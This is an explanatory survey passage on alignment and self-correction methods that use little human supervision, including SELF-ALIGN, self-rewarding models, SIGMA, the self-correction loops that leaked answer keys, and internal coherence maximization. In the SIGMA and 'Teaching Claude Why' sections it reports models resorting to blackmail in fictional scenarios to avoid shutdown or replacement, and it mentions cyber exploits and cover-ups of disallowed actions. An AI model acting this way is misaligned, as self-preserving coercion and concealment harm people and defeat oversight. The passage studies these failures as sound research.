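Later methods used less human-made seed data. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started from a base model, LLaMA-65b, instead of an assistant trained on human feedback, and report using fewer than 300 lines of human annotation. The model generates new user requests from 195 seed prompts. Given 16 principles and five worked examples, it writes down which principles apply to each request and then answers it. Fine-tuning on the answers alone then teaches the model to respond this way without the principles in its prompt.

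A count of lines doesn't show how people arrived at them. Sun and colleagues brainstormed the principles, drawing on Anthropic's constitution, the Bing chatbot and recent research on prompting. Twenty of the seed prompts describe types of question that a fixed model can't answer or may get wrong, such as questions about future events, so they include what people already knew about how models fail. When the trained model answered too briefly, the researchers wrote another prompt to get longer answers and trained on the results. Still, a few hundred lines are far fewer than the 77,000 annotations they list for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF.

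In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers and learn from the grades. For each new request, the model writes four answers and scores each out of five. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%.

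Before it rewarded itself, though, the model had learned from people how to answer and how to grade. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 3,200 human-written answers that human annotators had ranked highest, and on 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, but the researchers used human labels to filter them, keeping only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also wrote the five scoring criteria. The new requests came from Llama 2-Chat, a model trained with extensive human feedback, although an appendix shows that the self-rewarding model could write them too. The researchers used another outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive versions and decide when to stop training.

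The gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has better.

The most ambitious of these methods appears in *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, October 2026), which describes a model that improves its own alignment "given only a Model Spec" (a document about how it should behave) and some high-level prompts. The model writes pairs of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent has permission to act. It also writes the grading criteria, checks them against the document and grades its own answers. In tests on fictional scenarios where an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail or worse, the rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, although the training data contained only single exchanges about dilemmas and no agents at work.

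Most of the human input here is in the starting model and the document. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen 3.6-27B, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions and reason, and say the method needs such a model. They adapted the document from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and an earlier specification. They also supplied 12 domains and three "threat models", or possible sources of misaligned behaviour.

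A simpler baseline suggests how much these inputs achieve by themselves. The same model wrote prompts directly from the domains and threat models, answered them with the document in view, and was trained on its answers. This lowered the rate of unethical actions to 11.6%, achieving about nine-tenths of the full method's improvement on this test. The results are also harder to interpret because the blackmail scenarios have been public since 2025, and the pretraining data for Qwen 3.6, which came out in 2026, may have included descriptions of them.

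| Method | Starting model | Written rules | Human examples and labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Assistant trained on human feedback | 32 principles | 42,496 attack prompts, 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, a few worked examples |
| SELF-ALIGN (Dromedary) | Base model | 16 principles | 195 seed prompts, 5 worked examples |
| Self-rewarding | Base model | Five-point scoring prompt | 3,200 top-ranked answers, 1,630 gradings filtered by human rankings |
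| SIGMA | Model already tuned by its developers | Specification in eight sections, 12 domains, 3 threat models | None added |

The last row looks the least supervised only if one ignores the labels that Qwen's developers used. A company that already has a model like Qwen can reasonably count only the new labels. That count is less reasonable for judging whether a model could become aligned without human judgements, and Sun and colleagues' base model is better evidence for that.

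### Training on good behaviour and training on reasons

None of these comparisons separates the effect of principles from that of examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers built more tests of this type, called honeypots, in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often the resulting models chose the unethical option.

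| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 transcripts barely changed the rate in the second row, even though in every transcript the model refused a temptation much like those in the test. For the third row, the researchers added instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules while the model wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. The model acted equally well in both datasets, but in the third row's dataset its answers also explained why.

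Low honeypot scores did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did better on these audits than models trained on either the small or large honeypot dataset. The large dataset also contained reasons, so reasons alone can't explain the difference. It probably also helped that the advice was unlike the test, so the model could not succeed by learning to recognise honeypots. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

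The advice dataset still depended on a known failure. The researchers were worried that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests, and production of the dataset began with a summary of that behaviour. A model received this summary and Claude's constitution, listed the relevant principles, and developed dilemmas from them. Claude wrote answers to the dilemmas, then rewrote them with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no added data. The improvement evidently depended heavily on the constitution and on knowing which part of it to use.

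Another experiment relied less on knowing the failure in advance. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the published prompt for the first batch contains the constitution but no description of the failure. Training on both lowered the blackmail rate on the test from 65% to 19%. This is the best evidence in the study that written principles can prevent a failure nobody describes to the model. However, the researchers used the blackmail score to compare kinds of documents, so knowledge of the failure could still have influenced which kinds they preferred. *Model Spec Midtraining*, also from Anthropic in 2026, likewise reports that teaching a model the content of its specification helps later alignment training generalize.

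### How far written principles carry

Seven months after the study, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than a new experiment, and it doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who had seen the same problem when they trained on honeypots. They saw signs of it even with their better methods. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

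Together, the two accounts support using principles with reasons rather than known examples alone, at least where the model already understands the principle. A known example shows the right action in one situation, and the model may learn little beyond similar situations. A principle can apply to cases that nobody listed. Anyone can read 16 sentences of principles, which makes them easier to inspect than 135,296 comparisons that nobody could read and summarise.

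People used known examples to write the principles, decide which ones to stress and check whether the training had worked. The researchers already knew about the blackmail test, although it was new to the model. If nobody had seen the failure before, they could still have trained on the whole constitution, but they could not have summarised the worrying behaviour at the start or compared datasets by how well each suppressed it.

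Failures that appear after training are a harder test of the principles. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used their techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2026, Lindsey's list of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems still included cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

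## Self-correction that stops when the answer is right

In self-correction, a model criticises and revises its answer before the user sees it. Unlike Constitutional AI, this involves no retraining. Early papers reported large gains on mathematics and common-sense questions, but in several of them a program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right.

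### How the loop works

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical form of self-correction with three prompts. The first is the question. The second is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the third tells the model to improve its answer based on the problems it found. In one example, GPT-3.5 calculates that the gift bags for a party will cost $18, notices its mistake on review and corrects the total to $24. In another, it correctly calculates that a month of yogurt costs $75, then finds a mistake that isn't there and changes the answer to $37.50.

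Huang and colleagues found that earlier work by Kim, Shinn, Welleck and their colleagues had used the correct answer to decide when to end the loop. Under that rule, the loop would have stopped at $75, before the mistaken review. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) explains that the reflections in Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues' method, start from an external reward or evaluation signal, although the method is often cited as an example of a model learning from its own reflections. Some papers mentioned their use of labels only in less prominent sections.

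### Why the answer key can only help

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 70 right. A program then replaces the model's answers with random guesses, never trying the same option twice on a question. If the program stops whenever the answer is right, it changes only the 30 wrong answers. The correct option is equally likely to come up on the first, second or third guess, so each round adds about ten right answers, and accuracy rises from 70% to about 80%, then about 90%, then 100%.

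Without the answer key, the same guesses replace the right answers too. The 70 answers that were right become wrong and stay wrong. About ten of the other 30 are right in any given round, so accuracy drops to about 10% and stays there.

A formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covers both cases. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

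change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r − a·h

Stopping at the right answer sets h, the rate at which revision spoils right answers, to zero, so revision can't lower accuracy, however bad the revisions are. Without that rule, revision helps only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where r is the rate at which it repairs wrong answers and a is the starting accuracy. A model that starts at 70% has to repair wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95.5%, GPT-4's score on one of the benchmarks below, the ratio has to exceed 21.

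The answer key also gives the model information. If the program asks for a revision only when the answer is wrong, the model can infer from the request to "find problems" that there is a problem. On a four-option question, three such requests are enough to identify the correct answer by elimination.

### What was left without the key

Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the answer key on GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (common-sense questions with five options) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). The table gives accuracy in per cent after at most two revisions.

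| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. On CommonSenseQA, random guessing with the answer key would have reached 87.9% accuracy starting from GPT-3.5's first answers and 91.0% starting from GPT-4's, so GPT-4's own revisions did worse than this guessing. The guesser has an advantage because it always changes a wrong answer, whereas GPT-4 could keep one.

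The wording of the prompt contributed a lot to GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, pointed out that asking a model to "find problems" implies that its answer is wrong. They instead asked it to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one, and set the temperature to zero so that it always chose the most probable next word. GPT-3.5's accuracy then stayed about the same, rising at best from 75.92% to 76.49%, or about seven questions in 1,221. They conclude that language models can self-correct, but a gain this small is weak evidence for that.

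Huang and colleagues also tested a variant in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise one another's answers. This debate used nine responses per question and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, which needs neither criticism nor labels, scored 88.2%, so the gain from debate probably came from having several attempts to choose from.

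### Instructions that arrive with the feedback

A revision prompt can also help by supplying an instruction that the first prompt left out. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model gives itself feedback, was tested on a task where the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The feedback step checked for missing words, but the first prompt did not clearly say to include them all. In Huang and colleagues' replication, revision raised the share of words covered from 53.0% to 61.1% but took seven model calls instead of one.

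They then wrote a new first prompt that asked for *all* the words. It covered 81.8% in a single call, and applying the Self-Refine revisions to that output lowered coverage to 75.1%. No labels are involved, but a person specified the task more fully in the feedback prompt than in the original first prompt, and the difference was credited to the model's ability to correct itself.

### Which tasks benefit now

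More recent evidence is more favourable, but it depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models without answer keys or tools. In SAT problems, the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE consists of expert-level academic questions, here limited to multiple choice. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after revision.

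| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

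The SAT results are the best evidence that models can find and fix their own mistakes. Revision changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems, compared with up to 13.25% on the other benchmarks. The revision prompt told the model to check every clause, but a user can write that instruction without knowing any solutions. Within BBEH, gains were also larger on tasks that two language models had rated as easier to verify. Revision added 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house but lost 4.3 points on film recommendations.

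The BBEH results have the same kind of flaw that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. The first prompt tells the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from allowing the model to reason, which the first prompt could have done. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with a majority vote among the same number of attempts.

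On HLE, both prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, but the models had few right answers to begin with. DeepSeek initially answered 13.5% of the questions correctly. Its revisions changed 8.5% of all answers from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose. They corrected 17% of its wrong answers, but on a five-option question, switching to another option at random would correct 25%. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised its errors.

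Zhang's larger survey, of 29 open-weight models, is less encouraging. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%, although revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. The starting score is very low for school mathematics, so answer format or length limits may explain part of the gain. Zhang could check only two of the 82 results against the original paired records, so the counts are better treated as rough.

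Gemini Pro's small gains on BBEH and HLE may mean that stronger models already correct themselves while they reason, before they give a first answer. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, switched this reasoning off in four models and gave them 170 competition problems. Self-Refine then raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3% with no outside feedback. This shows that a second pass can help a model that has had little chance to think, but not that it helps one that has already checked its work.

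### How labels return through training

If revising every answer does harm, a system could learn when to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from a model's first response whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only where the classifier recommended it raised accuracy to 86.0%. But the classifier learned from examples labelled by whether revision had corrected or spoiled the answer. This method therefore still needs labels, as the old stopping rule did, but it needs them in advance instead of for each new question.

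Other researchers train the model itself to make better corrections. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews two methods that do this with reinforcement learning, SCoRe and S²R, and calls outcome feedback the "active ingredient". That feedback is a label when it comes from checking the model's answer against a known one. A model trained this way can still correct itself on a new problem without an answer key, so it is fair to call its behaviour self-correction. The supervision happened earlier, during training, and it is still unclear whether the skill carries over to problems unlike those with known answers.

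A few methods are designed to avoid labels in training as well. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a model to verify and correct its answers without labels, and describes this as rarely explored. These methods need another source of reward, such as a majority vote among the model's answers.

### When the instruction names the fault

Self-correction has a better record on bias and toxic language than on reasoning. In what researchers call moral self-correction, a typical instruction is "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, classify this method as relying on the model's internal knowledge, because the instruction is general and doesn't point out anything wrong in a particular answer.

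An instruction to avoid stereotypes contains no labels, but it specifies which fault to look for. With "Find problems with your answer", the model would have to work that out itself. The person who writes the instruction must know that models stereotype people and that this answer might do so.

The experiments suggest that much of the improvement comes from naming the fault in the instruction. Liu, Mao and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same instruction over several rounds and compared the results with answers given without it. In the first round, the instruction accompanied the original question, before the model had written anything to correct. On the social bias test, later rounds did not improve on the first, so the gain looks like the effect of a better first prompt. Repeating the instruction did help with removing toxic language from free text, which took several rounds.

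The instruction also determined the direction of the change. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions in some rounds, the model's activations immediately moved towards toxicity, even after rounds of moral instructions. They measured this with a probe trained on labelled toxic comments. A developer can use such instructions for any fault that people can describe, but this gives us no reason to expect a model told to avoid stereotypes to report a different fault that nobody mentioned.

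### Tests, tools and proof checkers

Stopping when the answer is right is a good rule when a program can check the answer without already having it. For a SAT problem, a few lines of code can check whether a proposed solution satisfies every clause. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, as long as the formal statement expresses what people wanted to prove. Programmers can run code against tests. Huang and colleagues accept the use of automatic tools and feedback from the environment, and object only to using the benchmark's correct answers as if they were such feedback.

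Tools can improve self-correction a lot. Zou, Wei and colleagues' own method splits a solution into a series of claims, checks them in order with mathematical software and revises from the first one that fails. Averaged over the four models, it reached 63.8%, while Self-Refine reached 50.3%. It corrected 152 wrong answers and made only five right ones wrong. The software calculated and searched but had no access to the answer key. However, the main comparison did not give the methods equal budgets, and on one model the tool-based method used about two and a half times as many tokens as Self-Refine.

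Tests are harder to classify because people write them. Tests that a programmer writes for a new task are part of its specification, and the programmer can write tests for the next task too. But if a researcher lets a model keep revising until it passes the hidden tests that also determine its final score, those tests work like an answer key.

The early papers therefore erred in how they described and compared their results. Huang and colleagues suggest dropping "self" from the name when a method uses outside feedback. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models on their own solutions to logic puzzles and explicitly treats the use of true solutions as a separate "oracle verifier" setting.

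## Training a model on labels it makes itself (internal coherence maximization)

A model can revise an answer until it passes a program's check, but most questions have no such program. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in January 2026, relies instead on agreement among a model's own answers. A base model labels a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others, then trains on those labels. On standard benchmarks, this worked about as well as training on golden labels. Later work found that golden labels had helped produce one of the results, and that much simpler methods do nearly as well.

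### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims that are true or false. A claim from GSM8K, for example, consists of a school mathematics problem, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", after which the model predicts "True" or "False". Write xᵢ for a claim, yᵢ for its label and D for the whole labelled set. The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

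P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

To compute one term, a program puts the other labelled claims into the prompt as examples, adds claim xᵢ and records the log probability the model gives to label yᵢ. The sum of these terms is close to zero, its maximum, when the model can confidently infer every label from the rest. A sum close to zero suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model already has.

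Unfortunately, labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σ Σ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and neither can two solutions to the same problem that end in different numbers. The combined score is

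U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability and starts at 50.

### Four claims about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that hacking unit tests (cheating to get code past its automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse.

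Four claims can be labeled true or false in 16 ways. The consistency rule requires opposite labels for claims 1 and 2, and for claims 3 and 4, which leaves four possible labelings. The choice among those depends on mutual predictability. If the model understands "harmless", knowing that claim 2 is true helps it predict that claim 4 is also true. The probabilities in the table are invented and assume, for simplicity, that all the labels in a row are equally predictable.

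| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × P(D) | Contradictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row is the right labelling. It beats its mirror image in the second row because the labels are the words "True" and "False", and the model learned what those words mean in pretraining. ICM, unlike CCS, therefore doesn't need anyone to choose a sign. An experiment on TruthfulQA supports this. When Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, whereas a method that scored both labellings equally might have ended up with the labels reversed.

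In this example the last row has the highest score, although it contains two contradictions. The double sum counts each contradiction twice, which makes the penalty 4, but that is small next to log probabilities multiplied by 50. Wen and colleagues similarly found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

### The search

Two thousand claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so ICM searches for a good one instead of trying them all. It starts by giving eight claims random labels. At each step, it picks a claim and assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability, given the other labelled claims. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the highest score.

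ICM always keeps a change that raises the total score. If a change lowers the score by d, ICM keeps it with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and slowly falls. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,000 steps. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

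### Results against golden and human labels

Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other tasks. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The table shows percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on each set of labels, except for CCS, which trains only a probe.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | CCS |
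|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 | 79.7 | not tested |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on three tasks and beat human labels by 2.5 points on Alpaca. The Alpaca result is a little less surprising because each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. A model trained on ICM's labels predicted the majority better than a model trained on individual opinions, which are noisy.

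The author-gender task best fits the method's purpose, because people are bad at it. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to identify which one the man wrote. Five paid annotators got 60% right, 20 points below the model. But when Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the measurements, the base model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with the 65% that Wen and colleagues had found. Golden labels in the prompt raised this only to about 78%, so the room for improvement was about 3 points instead of about 15.

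Part of the difference may come from a stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts. Llama's vocabulary usually attaches a space to the front of the next word, so after "The capital of France is" and an extra space, the model tends to predict a number. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly for prompts without examples and more for prompts with randomly labelled examples, and a weak baseline makes any method that improves on it look better.

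Besides failing on the poems about the sun, ICM may make errors that are hard to find. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with this set. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM's errors fit that understanding too, and a user could not find them by looking for labels that seem out of place.

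### A Claude assistant and the model that scored it

In their most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant. A pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The examples were too long to fit thousands into one prompt, so they split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all parts but one, and used the fine-tuned model to relabel the remaining part. They trained a reward model on the labels, then trained the assistant against it for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on what they call production-grade human labels.

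A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants' answers to prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The two did equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues call the scoring model "production-grade" but don't say what Anthropic trained it on. Anthropic lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and data from labelling services and paid contractors among the sources for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the scoring model probably learned from human judgements too. That doesn't put human labels into the assistant's training, but the two assistants' equal scores come from one reward model, and nobody reported whether people liked them equally.

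RewardBench also has its own preference labels, which test the reward models more directly. With 5,000 pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM's reward model agreed with those labels 79% of the time on average, and the one trained on human labels did better. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. However, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on only 512 human labels by 6%.

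The paper's first version, from June 2025, reported a result more favourable to ICM. In that version, Wen and colleagues used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% against that counterpart, so the human-supervised baseline was much weaker than the released model. Released models train for much longer and on much more data.

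### What people supplied

ICM starts from a base model, which brings in less supervision than the starting models of most methods described so far. The benchmarks are public, though, so the base model may have been trained on them. Wen and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, partly because the Llama models scored close to chance when asked directly. This argument is weak because ICM is meant to draw out knowledge that direct questions miss, which could include memorised answers. Their better evidence is that the data for the Claude assistant was not in the model's pretraining corpus.

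People contributed more through the data. ICM only labels answers, so the answers must already be in the dataset. TruthfulQA comes with true and false answers to each question, and Alpaca with two replies to each request. Language models wrote the GSM8K solutions, but the test set contains exactly two for each problem, one right and one wrong. The author-gender task pairs each man's post with a woman's, which required knowing the authors' genders. The rule that exactly one of "A is by the man" and "B is by the man" is true depends on that pairing.

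The training sets were also close to balanced. Shrivastava and colleagues count this among the "idealized conditions" of these experiments, along with clear right answers and no common feature more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that no method they and others tried was reliable without such conditions.

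The task sentence and the general consistency rules are easier to defend, because people can write them without knowing any answers. The settings are mostly harmless too. When the search was slow, Wen and colleagues lowered α to 20 or 30 without using validation labels. They started with eight random labels because early experiments did badly with none and with too many. They must have measured accuracy to know this, but a user can start with eight random labels on a new task without having the answers.

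Because the algorithm gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves, Wen and colleagues propose combining it with a constitution. People would write each principle, ICM would label which of two replies follows it better, and people would then check that the model interprets the principle as they intended. This check requires people to judge particular examples, or an AI system's account of them. It could take far fewer labels than ordinary training, but on tasks beyond human ability, people can't reliably make these judgements, which is the problem ICM was meant to avoid.

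### Golden labels in the TruthfulQA consistency rule

For TruthfulQA, the paper describes the consistency rule as a general one, that two different answers to a question can't both be true. Shrivastava and colleagues, who worked with the published code, report that the rule came from the golden labels, and that the model had to give two answers the same label if their golden labels matched and different labels if they didn't.

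They give the example "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" Four of the proposed answers are wrong: London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the general rule, a model could reject the first three, which are capitals, and accept Saint Petersburg. Under the golden-label rule, all four answers must be true or all four must be false. A model that knows London is a capital therefore also rejects Saint Petersburg, without knowing that Istanbul is bigger.

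A second leak is indirect. If ICM tries labelling all four answers "True", the prompt contains four claims that obviously contradict one another. The model may give those labels lower probability, which lowers their score and favours "False" for the whole group.

Six answers to one question have 64 possible labellings, and the golden-label rule permits only two of them, the correct one and its exact opposite. The golden labels therefore provide five of the six bits needed to label the answers, and the model has to supply only one. Even a mediocre judge can then do well. Suppose a model judges each of five answers correctly 70% of the time, independently. If it picks the permitted labelling that agrees with most of its judgements, it will label all five correctly 84% of the time.

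The two accounts may describe the same procedure. TruthfulQA often lists several correct answers in different words, so two answers can differ without conflicting. Applying the general rule therefore requires deciding which answers conflict, and grouping them by golden label is a convenient way to do that. A version without labels could ask a language model whether two answers contradict each other.

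Wen and colleagues thought their results seemed "too good to be true", so they checked for leaks in three ways. They repeated the experiment on different datasets, ran it on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and had one colleague replicate the findings with separate code on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. These are sensible precautions against accidentally training on the labels. But each data point also has an identifier that shows which combinations of labels are allowed. If the copied file kept the identifiers, it still contained most of the information in the labels. The replication would have revealed the problem only if the colleague had built new consistency groups.

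The leak does not explain the whole TruthfulQA result, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues dropped the consistency rule. The GSM8K and Alpaca rules do not have this leak, since a program can compare two final numbers, or reverse a comparison, without knowing which answer is right.

### Random labels and simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter by testing simple methods built from some of its components. They measured each method by the share of the gap it closed:

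gap closed = (accuracy of the method − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with golden labels − accuracy without examples)

The simplest method puts a few claims into the prompt with random labels, half "True" and half "False". The labels carry no information about which claims are true, but the examples demonstrate the kind of claim being judged and the words to answer with. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%. Golden labels reached about 68%, so random labels closed roughly 60% of the gap between the starting accuracy and golden labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of golden labels.

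The second method, bootstrapping, starts by having the model label some claims without any examples. A program then puts eight of those labelled claims into the prompt, again half "True" and half "False", and has the model label new claims. The program uses up to 128 of these new predictions as examples for the next round. In the consistent version, it also removes contradictions after each round by accepting the answer the model is most confident in and rejecting those that conflict with it.

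| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

For the fine-tuning result in the first row, the researchers trained on the predictions the model made after seeing random labels, not on the random labels themselves. They kept the golden-label rule for TruthfulQA to compare their results with ICM's, so the consistent method benefits from the leak on that benchmark.

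If random labels can close more than half of the gap, most of the improvement from golden labels in these prompts comes from something other than information about which claims are true. Matching golden labels on such tasks is then "not a very high bar", as Shrivastava and colleagues put it.

Researchers disagree about what makes ICM work. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, because dropping the consistency rule often left the best results unchanged and mainly made results less reliable (although on Alpaca, ICM without the rule almost always gave every claim the same label). A researcher who had mentored follow-up experiments said in the online discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper that they had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Bootstrapping with consistency supports this scepticism, since it never computes mutual predictability. But each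 new label in bootstrapping depends on earlier labels in the prompt, which tends to make the labels predictable from one another anyway. The experiments show that ICM's compute-heavy search adds little on these benchmarks, but not that agreement among labels is unimportant.

### More data, and a search that collapsed

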